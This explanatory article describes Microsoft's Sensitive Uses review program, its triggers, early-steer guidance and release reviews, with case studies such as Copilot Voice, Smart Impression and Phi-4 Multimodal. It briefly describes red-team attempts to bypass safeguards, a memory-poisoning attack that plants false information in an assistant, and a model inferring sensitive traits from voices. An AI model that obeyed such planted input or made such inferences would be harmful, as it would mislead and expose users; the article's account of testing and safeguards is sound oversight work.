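# Microsoft's Sensitive Uses and Emerging Technologies program and its review of generative AI

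## What Microsoft counts as a sensitive use of AI

Sensitive Uses is Microsoft's internal review program for AI that could seriously harm people. Employees who plan to build or sell such a system must report it. Specialists then work out what safeguards the project needs, or occasionally advise against it. Nearly all the public evidence about the program comes from Microsoft's own reports, policies and training material.

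The Office of Responsible AI, which Microsoft created in 2019, runs the program. The office also writes the company's AI policies, assigns responsibility for carrying them out and advises product teams on regulation. Its main rulebook is the Responsible AI Standard, a set of engineering requirements built on six principles that Microsoft adopted in 2018: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Microsoft wrote the first version in 2019 and published a second in 2022. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the company has since rebuilt the Standard, with separate chapters for developing and deploying AI.

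In these documents, generative AI means models and applications that create original content such as text, images or audio. Large language models are the kind that work with text. Developers train them on very large bodies of writing, and the models then reply to whatever a user types. Red teaming means deliberately probing a system for failures and openings for misuse, and Microsoft has had a dedicated AI Red Team since 2018. The company's risk work follows a sequence called "map, measure, manage", which it took from a framework by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Teams identify a system's risks, test how often those risks occur and how well the safeguards work, and then reduce the risks to an acceptable level.

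Microsoft gives two founding dates for the program. According to the timeline in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024), the company defined sensitive uses and established the program in 2017, two years before it created the Office of Responsible AI. *Governing AI* (2023), a Microsoft policy paper, dates the founding to 2019. The 2017 date seems better, since the timeline lists the program and the office as separate events. Microsoft's running totals of submissions start in 2019, however, so they leave out anything the program handled before then.

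### The three triggers

A project counts as a Sensitive Use when the foreseeable use or misuse of the AI meets at least one of three criteria, which Microsoft calls triggers. Microsoft illustrates each with an example:

- A consequential impact on a person's legal status or life opportunities, as with a system that prioritizes access to healthcare services.
- Significant physical or psychological injury, as with a workplace safety alert system in an industrial environment.
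- A restriction of a person's human rights, or of the ability to realize them, as with computer vision in public spaces that could limit the right to assembly.

Product teams work from a longer wording of the triggers in the Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template (Microsoft, 2022), the form they fill in for each AI system. The life-opportunities trigger covers legal rights and access to credit, education, employment, healthcare, housing, insurance and social welfare. It also covers the terms on which people get these things, so a lending system that influences interest rates would qualify even if it refuses nobody. The human rights trigger is broader still, since Microsoft notes on the form that AI can affect nearly every internationally recognized human right.

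One project can meet several triggers. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* explains that many healthcare projects do, because a tool may affect whether patients get care and may also injure them if it misses a health condition.

The phrase "use or misuse" includes uses a team never intended, so a team can't avoid review by saying it didn't design its system for them. The Impact Assessment Guide, which accompanies the template, gives the example of an invented hospital system that predicts how long surgery patients will stay (Microsoft, 2022). The team behind it lists five ways people might use or misuse the system. It designed the system for two of them, allocating beds and scheduling nurses' shifts. The other three are insurers denying benefits when a stay runs past the prediction, staff turning patients away because the system predicts a full ward, and someone hacking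 in to change the nurses' shifts. The team concludes that all five are Sensitive Uses and submits the system for review.

The list is the weak point, because the team that wants to build the product also imagines what could go wrong with it. To help, Microsoft asks teams to think like a hacker, consider what a non-expert might wrongly assume about the system, and imagine a very negative news story about it. This presumably helps some teams much more than others.

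### Restricted and unsupported uses

Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a voluntary filing under a framework led by the OECD, defines Sensitive Uses alongside two other Microsoft categories that are easy to confuse with it.

A restricted use is one that the Office of Responsible AI limits by rule, usually by restricting whether or how Microsoft may develop or deploy the system. The office updates its list of restricted uses from time to time, so teams have to check it at every impact assessment. Some recent additions respond to the European Union's AI Act, which has banned certain practices, including social scoring, since February 2025. They are meant to keep Microsoft's teams from designing or deploying systems for those practices. Microsoft also added screening questions to the internal tool that teams use for their responsible AI paperwork.

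An unsupported use is a reasonably foreseeable one that the team did not design or evaluate the system for, or one that Microsoft recommends customers avoid. Microsoft's example is software that reads handwriting. A customer might want to use it to check whether the signature on a form is authentic, but that use is unsupported because nobody designed or tested the software for it.

Microsoft sets the rule for a restricted use before a project begins, whereas a Sensitive Use needs a review to decide how to handle the particular project. A use is unsupported if it falls outside what the team built and tested the system to do. An unsupported use can also be sensitive, as the insurer's use is in the hospital example.

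### How a case moves through review

Every AI system at Microsoft begins with an impact assessment. Under the second version of the Standard, released publicly in June 2022 (Microsoft, 2022), teams complete the assessment early, typically while defining what the product is for, and need their reviewers' approval before development starts. The form contains the triggers as yes-or-no questions, and a team that answers yes to any must report the system to the Office of Responsible AI.

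Teams can get help from a Responsible AI Champion, an employee whom senior leaders choose from their own part of the company to advise colleagues on the Standard. Microsoft started the Champions program in 2020. Champions work with engineers and with field staff who deal with customers, which matters because a case can begin with either a Microsoft product or a customer's request.

Microsoft's 2024 report describes one case from start to finish, the review of Copilot for Security, a generative AI tool that helps security analysts investigate suspicious activity on their organization's systems. During its impact assessment, the product team, supported by its Champion, noticed that the tool might count as a sensitive use and submitted it early in development. The Sensitive Uses team confirmed that it did. The reviewers, the product team and the Champion then mapped the risks together. One risk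 was that analysts could come across offensive content or malicious code in the material they were investigating. Analysts may need to see such content, so the product team had the tool show it on request rather than block it, as a consumer product might. The team also improved the messages that warn users against relying too heavily on the output, and it dealt with responsible AI problems weekly as the release widened. Microsoft says the process made the product safer, but it does not separate what the reviewers required from what the product team would have done anyway, so it is hard to tell how much the review changed.

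The reviewers, now called the Sensitive Uses and Emerging Technologies team, have backgrounds in engineering, cybersecurity, product management, public policy, international relations, user research, data science, social sciences and law, according to Microsoft. Cases with a particularly high impact also go before the Sensitive Uses Panel, a group of researchers, engineers and policy staff from across the company who know fields such as human rights, privacy, security and the social sciences.

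A review ends in guidance and requirements for that one project, which can exceed the Standard's general rules. The requirements are binding, at least on paper, because the Standard obliges teams to follow them. If the system later falls short of certain release criteria, such as whether people can oversee it effectively, the team must consult the office on a plan for managing the gap until it is closed. Teams must also check their systems against the definitions of sensitive and restricted uses at least once a year, so a product that has newly come under those definitions should return for review.

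### A facial recognition request

In an earlier case that did not involve generative AI, the reviewers reached different decisions on different uses of one technology. Microsoft describes the case in *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, a training module for other organizations. An unnamed law enforcement agency asked for a facial recognition system to supplement its existing identity checks. The agency wanted to use it to check drivers' identities during traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and verify prisoners' identities as they moved through the facility.

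A Microsoft employee submitted all three scenarios through the company's central intake tool. A Champion gathered the facts with the Office of Responsible AI, the account teams and the customer. At this stage a Champion also looks for past cases that might already answer the question. All three went up to a working group of specialists, which decided on each separately.

| Scenario | Decision | Reasons or conditions |
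|---|---|---|
| Traffic stops | Microsoft would not support it | The technology and its surroundings were too immature to contain the harm from errors |
| Prison check-in | Microsoft could support a proof of concept | Human control over the system, staff training, two-way feedback with Microsoft, and a fresh consultation before any wider deployment |
| Movement inside the prison | Microsoft could support a proof of concept | The same conditions as for check-in |

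The working group called the traffic-stop scenario premature. Microsoft explains that identifying people in uncontrolled environments can lead to wrongful arrests, and cites research in which AI misidentified women and minorities more often. Staff raised these concerns with the customer, who dropped the idea. The module first describes the request as checking drivers' identities, but the scenario the working group rejected is a patrol looking for "persons of interest". The patrol sounds considerably more intrusive, and it is unclear whether the working group would also have rejected checking drivers' identities alone.

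The module describes an older committee structure, in which the specialists belonged to the Sensitive Uses Working Group of Aether, an internal AI advisory committee that Microsoft set up in 2017. Harder cases could go to the full Aether Committee, which advised the company's senior leadership team, and senior leaders made the final decision on novel, high-impact cases. In Microsoft's later accounts, the office's Sensitive Uses team handles the review and the Panel takes the hardest cases.

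The older wording of the triggers was also narrower in places. It covered AI that might directly result in the *denial* of services such as housing or insurance, while the 2022 template covers any effect on access or terms. The older human rights trigger required a "significant restriction" of freedoms, and the template has no such qualifier. More projects should qualify under the newer wording, even if what Microsoft builds stays the same.

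Microsoft can decline to proceed with a system under the program, though outsiders have little means of checking how often it does. Owen Larter of Microsoft told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published on openparliament.ca, that when a system triggers a review, the company considers whether it can move forward with it at all. He said these discussions include facial recognition systems. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports the company's claim that it has declined to build and deploy specific AI applications.

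### Systems without a single use

The prison case was manageable because each scenario had a definite user, task and place. Microsoft's method depends on these details, and it tells teams to begin an impact assessment with an intended use, defined as who will use the system, what they will achieve with it and where they will be at the time. The reviewers could reject facial recognition at the roadside and allow a trial of it inside a prison because the uses were distinct, although the underlying technology was much the same.

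Some technologies were hard to review this way even before generative AI became common in Microsoft's products. When Microsoft (2022) announced the second version of the Standard, it said that it would carefully analyze every AI system that purports to infer people's emotional states, from faces or by any other means. Experts had noted that scientists do not agree on what emotions are, and had questioned whether such inferences hold across regions and demographic groups. Those problems arise in most of the settings where a customer might use the capability.

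Large language models, which spread widely through Microsoft's products from 2023, made this difficulty common. The triggers apply to a particular use, but a single model can draft a cover letter, summarize a medical record and answer a question about a visa. For platform technology that could serve many settings, Microsoft had advised teams to list "one or a few examples" and think through the harms from there. That advice is workable for a service with a handful of typical customers, but it leaves out most of what people will do with a general chatbot.

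The word "foreseeable" also leaves the scope unclear. Read broadly, it would make almost every chatbot a Sensitive Use, since someone will certainly ask it a health question, such as one about chest pain. Microsoft reports that people ask its consumer products, including the Bing search engine and the Copilot assistant, more than 50 million health questions a day. If teams instead count only the uses they have written down, a product can take on a sensitive role that nobody submitted for review.

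Microsoft's more recent cases suggest that it now considers a system's capabilities as well as its uses when deciding what to review. Copilot Cowork, released in 2026, is an AI agent that carries out tasks for the user, such as sending emails and scheduling meetings. These are routine office tasks, but Cowork still qualified for a Sensitive Uses review. Microsoft cites Cowork's "agentic capabilities" as the reason, but doesn't name the trigger they met.

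## How the program came to give guidance on new technologies

When many product teams adopt the same new capability at once, reviewing their projects one at a time means working out the same risks repeatedly. Some of those projects also meet none of the three triggers, so the reviewers may never see them. Microsoft therefore issues early-steer guidance, provisional advice to engineers on building with a new AI technology before the company has a formal policy for it. The team that reviews Sensitive Uses also writes this guidance.

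### Guidance, case decisions and formal policy

A Sensitive Uses review sets binding requirements for one project, while a formal policy such as the Responsible AI Standard binds every team whose system falls within its scope. Early-steer guidance is for any engineering team working with a given technology, but Microsoft calls its contents "actionable recommendations" and doesn't say that teams must follow them.

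Daniel Kluttz, who leads the team, said on Microsoft's podcast series *AI Testing and Evaluation* that its guidance puts Microsoft's policies into effect for new technologies ahead of the formal policymaking process, which "can take a bit of time." The company's existing rules still apply in the meantime. In the formal process, the Office of Responsible AI first decides what needs a policy, based on new regulation, pre-release reviews, red teaming, product plans and incidents. It then consults researchers, engineers, lawyers and policy experts while another team builds the tools and technical instructions. Engineering teams get an introduction to the policy before it takes effect. Microsoft says it streamlined these steps in 2024, but a product could still easily reach customers before they are complete.

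The team bases its guidance on Sensitive Uses cases, input from researchers and product strategists inside Microsoft, and its own monitoring of wider developments in AI. The guidance can serve as a basis for formal policy, and Microsoft also uses it in its public policy work. A new policy changes what later projects have to do, and some of those projects reach the team as new cases.

The guidance seems to be voluntary, so a team in a hurry could presumably ignore it. But if the project is a Sensitive Use, the same specialists will review it and can make their advice a requirement. For other projects, the advice is harder to enforce until a formal policy is adopted.

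The program judges uses of technology, but it also gives guidance on technologies themselves. In the podcast, Kluttz endorsed a principle from Alta Charo, a professor of law and bioethics, who had said that the United States regulates the things that use genome editing rather than genome editing itself. He said Microsoft thinks of its internal oversight in a similar way. Charo also distinguished hazards from risks. A hazard is something that can go wrong with the technology itself, such as an edit that changes the wrong gene. The risk also depends on how likely the hazard is to cause harm, which depends on the application. Kluttz did not apply this distinction to early-steer guidance, but it fits well. The program can warn every team that a synthetic voice model may imitate a real person, then use case reviews to work out how much that matters in a particular product.

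### The summer of 2022

Microsoft had to assess a new language model quickly when its partner OpenAI gave it early access. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote in *Meeting the AI moment* (2023) that a small group of senior leaders and responsible AI experts began using the model early in the summer of 2022 and found that advances they had expected around 2033 would arrive in 2023.

That summer a team from several disciplines worked with OpenAI to assess the technology without any added safeguards. The purpose was to establish a baseline, without which it is hard to choose safeguards or tell how much they help. The team found that the model could produce content that perpetuated stereotypes and could make up convincing but false answers, which Smith described as well-known risks. Researchers, policy experts and engineers then had to build new ways of measuring the harms, and Smith said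 that much of this work had no precedent.

Smith did not name the model, but it was probably GPT-4. Microsoft wrote in a May 2023 policy paper that it first analyzed GPT-4 in late summer 2022, and it described the same kind of testing, in which red teamers tried to make the model produce harmful responses. The results informed OpenAI's development of the model and the early safeguards for the new Bing, the search engine with a built-in chatbot that Microsoft launched in February 2023.

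Bing is an example of what Microsoft asked of engineers at the time. They built measurements for harmful content, successful attempts to bypass the safeguards, and ungrounded output, meaning content that the source material given to the system does not support. They tested each change against these before putting it into production. They also gave the model text from the top search results, instructed it to base its answers on that text, and added references so that users could check the answers. Some problems appeared only after people began using the preview. Very long chats could become repetitive or drift from the intended tone, so Microsoft limited the number of exchanges in a session until it could find a better fix. Kluttz told the podcast's host that Bing Chat was the most memorable sensitive use he had reviewed.

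All of this work was on one product. It is much less clear when the office first advised engineers on other teams about generative AI, or what it asked them to do. Microsoft has not published any early-steer guidance on language models or image generators from 2022 or 2023. The policy paper's account of the program does not mention any, and neither does *Reflecting on our responsible AI program*, by Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's Chief Responsible AI Officer.

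The formal requirements for generative AI, which Microsoft adopted in 2023, are better documented. According to Microsoft's summary, a team using a ready-made model had to study the available information about its capabilities and limits, then apply the "map, measure, manage" sequence to its own product. Teams also had to tell users about the role of generative AI, label AI-generated images, and let people review outputs before using them. Microsoft says it based these requirements on the Responsible AI Standard. They may also draw on earlier informal advice, but the company doesn't say so.

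### What the cases taught the reviewers

As generative AI cases increased in 2023, the reviewers repeatedly found, across products, that chatbots could make unfounded claims about people. Microsoft illustrates this with a chatbot that answers employees' questions about workplace benefits. Its grounding data, the material it is supposed to answer from, covers topics such as health insurance and leave. A manager might ask it how well a particular employee is performing. Nothing in the benefits documents answers that question, but a language model may still produce a fluent, believable reply, and the manager may act on it. This misuse is foreseeable and could affect the employee's job.

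Microsoft lists three mitigations. Developers can use the system message, the standing text that guides the model's behavior, to specify which questions the chatbot should answer. They can also make sure answers draw on the right source data, and isolate private data so the chatbot cannot access it. Isolating private data addresses a somewhat different danger, because a chatbot connected to real performance reviews might give an accurate answer to someone who has no right to it. A check for ungrounded output would not catch that, since the source material would support the answer.

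Microsoft presents the chatbot as an illustration and doesn't name a product or report how well the mitigations worked. It says the Sensitive Uses team gave product teams guidance on mitigations for that specific use. The same guidance would have been useful to anyone building a chatbot on company documents, but Microsoft doesn't say whether the reviewers wrote it up for everyone.

The clearest example of case reviews leading to a general policy is an older one, Custom Neural Voice, a Microsoft service that creates an artificial voice nearly identical to a real person's. People at risk of losing their voices can use it to preserve them, but an impostor could use it to deceive listeners. The service went through several Sensitive Uses reviews as Microsoft made it more widely available. The resulting controls included an application form for customers, a list of acceptable uses, a way of obtaining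 the speaker's consent, and technical checks that the speaker was actively taking part.

Microsoft says the Sensitive Uses process also led to its Limited Access policy, which applies similar controls to other sensitive services on its cloud platform. Customers must apply, disclose their intended use, and show that it matches one Microsoft has already approved. Kluttz described such services as having "graduated" from individual assessment into a standing program. This policy came from reviews of actual products, whereas early-steer guidance is supposed to reach engineers while they are still building.

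### Audio, image editing and agents

In 2024, according to Microsoft, the team drafted early-steer guidance on audio-based systems, image editing and AI agents. This is the first such guidance whose subjects are publicly known. Microsoft has not published the texts, so the following discussion of the concerns they likely address is based on its descriptions of the technologies and of related cases.

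In the same year, the team reviewed a voice feature for Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and one of the risks it considered was that the system might imitate a real person's voice. Image editing raises different problems from image generation because a user can alter a photograph of someone who never agreed to the change. Agents raise concerns about a system's actions as well as its output. Microsoft noted that many of its more recent cases involved software that coordinates several models, outside tools and data sources. In such software, an error in one step can carry over into the next.

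In its 2026 report, Microsoft says it supplemented the Standard with "targeted guidance" in 2024 and 2025. The subjects include the earlier topics as well as persistent memory and computer-use agents. An assistant with persistent memory keeps information about a user from one conversation to the next. A computer-use agent operates websites or programs on a person's behalf, as Browse with Copilot does in Microsoft's Edge browser.

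A single review before release may not be enough, for example, when an assistant has memory. Reviewers examine the assistant before it has built up memories of its real users, and its behavior may change as it does. Someone may also manipulate it into remembering false information, an attack called memory poisoning that Microsoft's AI Red Team has studied. A planted falsehood could affect many later conversations, including some that seem unrelated to the attack. Microsoft acknowledges that one-time assessments work less well for systems whose behavior changes through use and memory.

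An outline of some of what engineers now learn about agents is public. Microsoft has developed methods for anticipating how an agent could fail or be attacked, and more than 3,000 engineers attended workshops on them. The methods cover agents that misuse their tools, gain permissions they should not have, or interfere with one another. Microsoft has built these methods into its security rules and the Responsible AI Standard. It does not say that they began as early-steer guidance, although the two cover some of the same subjects.

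### The team and its name

The documents don't show exactly when the Sensitive Uses team took on this second task. Microsoft's policy paper of May 2023 and its transparency report of May 2024 both refer to the Sensitive Uses program and team. The earliest known use of the joint name is in Credo AI's *Daniel Kluttz*, a speaker biography for a 2024 summit, which gives his job title as "Senior Director of Sensitive Uses and Emerging Technologies". The month is unclear, so the title may have been in use before the transparency report came out.

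In its 2025 report, Microsoft uses the joint name for the team's work throughout 2024. Microsoft may have applied a newer name to earlier work, but the biography shows that at least the title existed that year. In its 2026 report, Microsoft says the Office of Responsible AI launched the Emerging Technologies program, or EmTech, in 2025. EmTech examines frontier capabilities such as memory and computer use, looks for risks that formal policy may not yet address, and issues early-steer guidance. The team was already drafting such guidance in 2024, so the launch probably gave existing work a formal structure, which fits Kluttz's remark in the podcast that Emerging Technologies was "relatively new" as a formal program.

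The founding date of Sensitive Uses is uncertain. Kluttz said the program began among the Aether advisory committee's experts in Microsoft Research and then moved to the Office of Responsible AI, which he joined in 2019. Microsoft likewise wrote in its 2023 policy paper that the program began under Aether in 2018 and has operated from the office since 2019, so 2019 seems to be the year of the move. But in 2024 Microsoft gave the founding date as 2017.

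In 2023 the team already included former diplomats, academic researchers and machine learning engineers. Kluttz is a sociologist and former lawyer who came from the University of California, Berkeley. This mix of backgrounds would be useful for advising on products still in development, but Microsoft doesn't say that it recruited people for that purpose.

Microsoft also had a separate Ethics & Society team. It moved some members into user research and design teams, then wound down the team, which affected the seven people who remained. Crampton wrote that the decision reflected Microsoft's experience of which structures best spread responsible AI practices across the company.

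### Guidance and the rebuilt Standard

Until recently, Microsoft updated its rules by adding to the 2022 Standard. It added the generative AI requirements in 2023 and the targeted guidance over the next two years. The rebuilt Standard's structure should make such additions easier. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams worked on the rebuild, according to Microsoft, and the company analyzed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws.

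The new Standard has two types of requirement. Core requirements apply to each of three layers of technology: models, the platform services that developers build on, and finished applications. Scenario requirements apply only in particular cases, such as frontier models, agents or sensitive interactions. The first core requirement is to "know" the technology by identifying any capabilities or uses that need further assessment. A team building an agent for office work, for example, would have to meet the core requirements for applications and then the scenario requirements for agents.

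Under this structure, if early-steer guidance on computer-use agents proves sound, Microsoft can write it into a scenario requirement that binds every team building such agents, without revising the rules for everyone else. Microsoft says the new structure makes it simpler for guidance to inform either type of requirement, but it doesn't identify any requirement that came about this way.

The scenario requirements for frontier models reflect Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, a policy on advanced capabilities that people could misuse to threaten national security or public safety. Microsoft traces the framework to voluntary commitments that it and fifteen other AI organizations made in May 2024.

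The origin of the new Sensitive Interactions Policy is less clear. The policy covers open-ended conversation, and memory and personalization across sessions, and is meant to reduce the risks of social and emotional interactions with AI. Teams must use techniques that prevent a system from behaving as if it were human and set boundaries that help users avoid emotional entanglement. Young people get stronger protections. For consumer products, the safeguards include responses designed for conversations about self-harm, age-based access controls, and parental controls.

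Memory is also one of EmTech's subjects, so its guidance may well have contributed to this policy. But Microsoft says only that it refined its policies and practices on memory using the findings of a workshop with a range of participants.

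## How generative AI launches are reviewed

Microsoft gives engineers guidance and policy on how to build a product, and it also checks the product before release. The general check is the generative AI release review, in which responsible AI experts examine how a team has handled the risks. Products that meet one of the three triggers get a Sensitive Uses review as well. The Deployment Safety Board and the Frontier Governance Framework cover only the most capable models.

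### Four separate checks

| Check | What triggers it | Who decides | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI release review | A planned release of a generative AI model, product or feature | Responsible AI experts from across Microsoft | Recommendations and requirements to meet before launch |
| Sensitive Uses review | A foreseeable use or misuse that meets one of the three triggers | The Sensitive Uses and Emerging Technologies team, with the Sensitive Uses Panel advising on the hardest cases | Requirements for that project, or occasionally a refusal |
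| Deployment Safety Board | A frontier model that reaches capability thresholds agreed between Microsoft and OpenAI | A joint Microsoft-OpenAI board | A review before the model's first release or later deployment |
| Frontier Governance Framework | A highly capable model that may have certain dangerous capabilities | Not named in Microsoft's transparency reports | Capability assessments, safeguards and a deployment decision |

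A product can need both a release review and a Sensitive Uses review. Microsoft requires teams preparing a generative AI release to identify high-impact uses for additional expert review. Most releases don't seem to need the second review, since the company handled about five times as many release reviews as Sensitive Uses reviews between July 2025 and June 2026. Adding a language to a chatbot, for example, would probably require only the release review. Sensitive Uses also covers AI that isn't generative, such as older facial recognition systems.

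Microsoft and OpenAI established the processes of their joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021, according to a paper Microsoft wrote for the UK AI Safety Summit (Microsoft, 2023). When a model reaches the agreed thresholds, staff document in detail how they identified, tested and reduced its risks, including adversarial testing and outside evaluations where appropriate. The review also covers the model's capabilities. Microsoft then runs its own safety review of the model inside a finished product, where it can add safeguards and measure their effect.

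By late 2023, the joint Microsoft-OpenAI board had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4. Microsoft's account leaves out the thresholds, the board's members and what happens if the two companies disagree. Microsoft expected the process to evolve and didn't mention the board in its 2024 description of the OpenAI partnership, so the board's later role is unclear.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) sets capability thresholds in three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyberoperations; and advanced autonomy. Microsoft monitors models for early signs of these capabilities and assesses those that need it in more depth. Under the updated *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), less capable models remain under the company's broader AI rules.

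Microsoft's report does not make clear whether the update added a new assessment for models or only described existing practice more fully. Microsoft says the update clarifies how it tracks harmful manipulation and loss of control, and adds details about red teaming and risk modeling, but does not change operational policy. Elsewhere in the report, it says it updated the framework "to address loss of control risks."

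### An early launch: the new Bing

The new Bing ran on GPT-4, so both the model and the product needed review. The Deployment Safety Board reviewed GPT-4, but Microsoft doesn't say whether the board did so before people began using Bing's preview.

After testing the model itself with OpenAI, Microsoft put the Bing application through many rounds of red teaming. Some testers tried to break its safeguards, while others used it without hostile intent and looked for problems. Microsoft added classifiers, models that flag harmful text, to check users' messages and Bing's replies. When a classifier flagged something, Bing could withhold the reply, change the topic or send the user to ordinary search results. Red teamers from different regions kept testing the product after release, and Microsoft used their findings to expand the datasets it used to improve Bing.

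Kluttz's team almost certainly gave Bing a Sensitive Uses review, although Microsoft's 2023 policy paper is a little inconsistent on this. The paper's case study of the launch credits several groups, including the Office of Responsible AI and the Aether committee, but doesn't mention the program. Its conclusion, however, gives Bing's development as an example of the higher-risk or novel cases for which Sensitive Uses is critical, and Kluttz counted Bing Chat among the sensitive uses he had reviewed. Neither source says what triggered the review or what the reviewers required.

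### How the release review works

The product team begins the review by completing an impact assessment and the usual privacy and security reviews, testing for the risks it has found, and adding safeguards. Microsoft provides central tools for common problems. For example, it gives teams a tool for measuring ungrounded output and advice on designing safeguards against it.

In 2023, senior experts examined the test results and safeguards and could set further requirements before launch. If they found gaps, they worked with the product team and its leaders to decide what to do. Microsoft also favors releasing a product to a small group first, since some problems appear only in use. Microsoft's descriptions of this review mention extra requirements but give no example of a launch that the experts stopped.

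Microsoft illustrates the process with Copilot Studio, a 2023 product that lets customers without programming skills build their own chatbots. The main concern was that these chatbots would give ungrounded answers. After the team adjusted the system message, the pass rate on questions within a chatbot's subject rose from 88.6 to 95.7 percent. Citation accuracy rose from 85 to 90 percent after further changes. The chatbots also declined fewer questions, which is important because a chatbot can avoid ungrounded answers by refusing to answer. Microsoft doesn't say how many questions it tested, or whether the reviewers asked for any of these changes.

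Teams also go through review when they change an existing product. In 2024, more teams submitted cases because they were switching to a newer model, adding images or audio, or supporting more languages. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Excel and other office software, goes through review before every release cycle.

#### The central tool

With more than 1,300 cases to handle in 2024, Microsoft introduced an internal workflow tool that put the Responsible AI Standard's requirements in one place. From mid-September, a dashboard tracked which parts of the company were using the tool and which requirements they had completed. A wider network of employees, including Responsible AI Champions, helped teams prepare their documents before the experts saw them. The experts still had to judge how well teams had met the requirements, which the dashboard could not show.

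Microsoft says its reviews that year covered every flagship model it added to the Azure OpenAI Service, through which it offers OpenAI's models to customers. They also covered every release of Phi, its own family of small language models. The AI Red Team tested all of these models too. Microsoft doesn't define "flagship", so it is unclear what checks the other OpenAI models on the service received.

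Red teamers found that Phi-4 Multimodal, a model that accepts speech, inferred sensitive information about people from their voices in 27 percent of test prompts, most often their personality or the country or region they came from. A system message telling the model not to make such inferences reduced the rate to 0.4 percent. This improvement depends on developers keeping the message, and because Microsoft released the model openly, someone could presumably run it without one.

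#### Automatic routing

By mid-2026, Microsoft had changed how teams enter the review. Employees now answer a few factual questions about their product, and the system automatically directs them to the relevant requirements. Microsoft says this helps non-experts understand the initial risks and keeps the requirements in proportion to the launch.

Factual questions should also produce more consistent answers. Two teams may disagree about whether a product is risky, but they should agree about whether it can send an email without the user's approval. If the questions miss a danger, however, a risky product could face too few requirements. Microsoft says it added quality control to make sure that assessments fit the product, but doesn't explain how this works or say whether an expert still examines every low-risk release in detail.

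More recently, assessment teams reviewed the test results and safeguards for Microsoft's image generators, MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2, at every release checkpoint. While testing MAI-Image-1, the developers found that the model could include children when a prompt only implied them, such as "people jumping on a trampoline". They made the safety system more sensitive, accepting that it would also block some harmless images.

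MAI-Image-2's developers manually reviewed more than 2,000 images and found very few that were potentially harmful. Microsoft ran further tests before offering the model on Foundry, its platform for AI developers, and then tightened the filters for images of children. Bing Image Creator, which uses the same model, has additional safeguards. Microsoft therefore checks a model again when it moves into a new setting, much as it did with GPT-4 and Bing.

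### Three products with Sensitive Uses reviews

Microsoft describes the Sensitive Uses reviews of Copilot for Security, Copilot Voice and Smart Impression in some detail, but it doesn't say which trigger any of these products met. Its comments on health products suggest which one applied to Smart Impression.

#### Copilot for Security

An ordinary content filter could make Copilot for Security much less useful, because the evidence of an attack may include a malicious script or a threatening email. If the tool hid the script, an analyst might not be able to work out what the attacker did. The tool shows such material only on request, which also gives analysts some control over when they see it.

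The product team also refined its measures of grounding and checked its approach with subject matter experts. An unsupported claim from the tool could lead an analyst to disable the wrong account or dismiss a real attack, so it matters that the tool only suggests next steps and the analyst decides.

Microsoft gives no test results for the grounding work. It also does not say how often analysts followed bad advice, which would help show whether the warnings against overreliance worked.

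#### Copilot Voice

Copilot Voice, which Microsoft released in October 2024, uses the audio capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-4o model to let people talk with the Copilot assistant. Microsoft says it put the product through Sensitive Uses review because voice and audio bring new risks. Novelty is not one of the three triggers for that review, so this doesn't fully explain why the product qualified.

The reviewers coordinated red teams from inside and outside Microsoft, which tested both GPT-4o and the Copilot application, with and without additional safeguards. Comparing these versions can show whether a problem comes from the model and whether the product's safeguards fix it. The reviewers then helped the product team design broader tests, which covered imitation of a person's voice, spoken attempts to bypass the safeguards, and the generation of third-party content.

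The tests used conversations collected from human evaluators, along with artificial ones in which a language model tried to get Copilot to break its rules. A language model also judged the results, and people checked its judgments by reading the text or listening to the audio. Listening is essential for detecting voice imitation, because a transcript can't show that a voice sounds like a particular person. In other tests that year, Microsoft assessed audio by transcribing it and analyzing the text.

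To prevent imitation, the product team added a mechanism that blocks any output that differs too much from the voices users can choose. This approach is sensible because Microsoft only needs to know how Copilot should sound, rather than have a recording of everyone it might imitate. However, the mechanism could miss an imitation of someone whose voice is close to a permitted one.

The review shaped the testing, and the reviewers helped write the product's public documentation. Microsoft doesn't say whether the reviewers required the block on unfamiliar voices or the product team proposed it. It also doesn't name the outside red teams or report how often Copilot imitated a voice before and after the safeguards.

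#### Smart Impression

Smart Impression is a feature of PowerScribe One, a set of tools for radiologists. A radiologist records findings from a scan and then writes an "impression", which summarizes the important findings and recommends what to do next. Other medical staff use the impression to guide the patient's care. Smart Impression uses a language model to draft the impression from the radiologist's findings.

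Microsoft says this was a Sensitive Use because it used generative AI to support healthcare decisions. Health projects often meet both the life opportunities and injury triggers, but injury seems the better fit here because a mistaken summary could lead to the wrong treatment.

The main risk was a draft that didn't match the findings. For each release cycle, the product team ran automated tests and had practicing radiologists evaluate the output. It tracked several kinds of discrepancy, including:

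- A finding in the draft that did not appear in the reference impression or the report.
- A missing anatomical location or position for a finding in the reference impression.

A test that only checked for invented findings would not catch the missing location. This omission could be dangerous, because a doctor who reads that a patient has a suspicious nodule also needs to know where it is.

Microsoft is clearer about the reviewers' influence in this case, saying that the product team added the safeguards to meet the reviewers' requirements. The feature is off by default, and the radiologist has to request a draft with a button or voice command. The radiologist then sees a message that the text is AI-generated and needs checking. They can edit or discard the draft, and it can't enter the patient's medical record without their approval.

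Microsoft first tried the feature in a private preview with more than 100 US radiologists, covering 40,000 reports. In interviews and site visits, the radiologists said the results were acceptable for real work, saved time and reduced mental effort. The team used their feedback and edits to improve the model. By the end of the later public preview, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged, and almost three quarters needed no more than minor edits.

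These figures show that many radiologists found the drafts useful, but they are weaker evidence that the drafts were accurate. A busy radiologist might approve a draft without noticing an error, and Microsoft says that in its health reviews it often looks for ways to reduce this kind of overreliance. The company doesn't report how often the drafts contained each type of discrepancy or how many errors radiologists missed, so it is difficult to judge how well the required human check protects patients.

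## What the published figures and outside tests show

Microsoft chooses which cases to describe in its reports, so those cases may not be typical. The totals cover everything employees submitted, which makes them a better guide to the program's growth, but they don't measure how well the program works. The outside evidence mostly concerns Microsoft's other checks.

### Case numbers from 2019 to 2026

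Microsoft's three reports cover different periods, with gaps between them.

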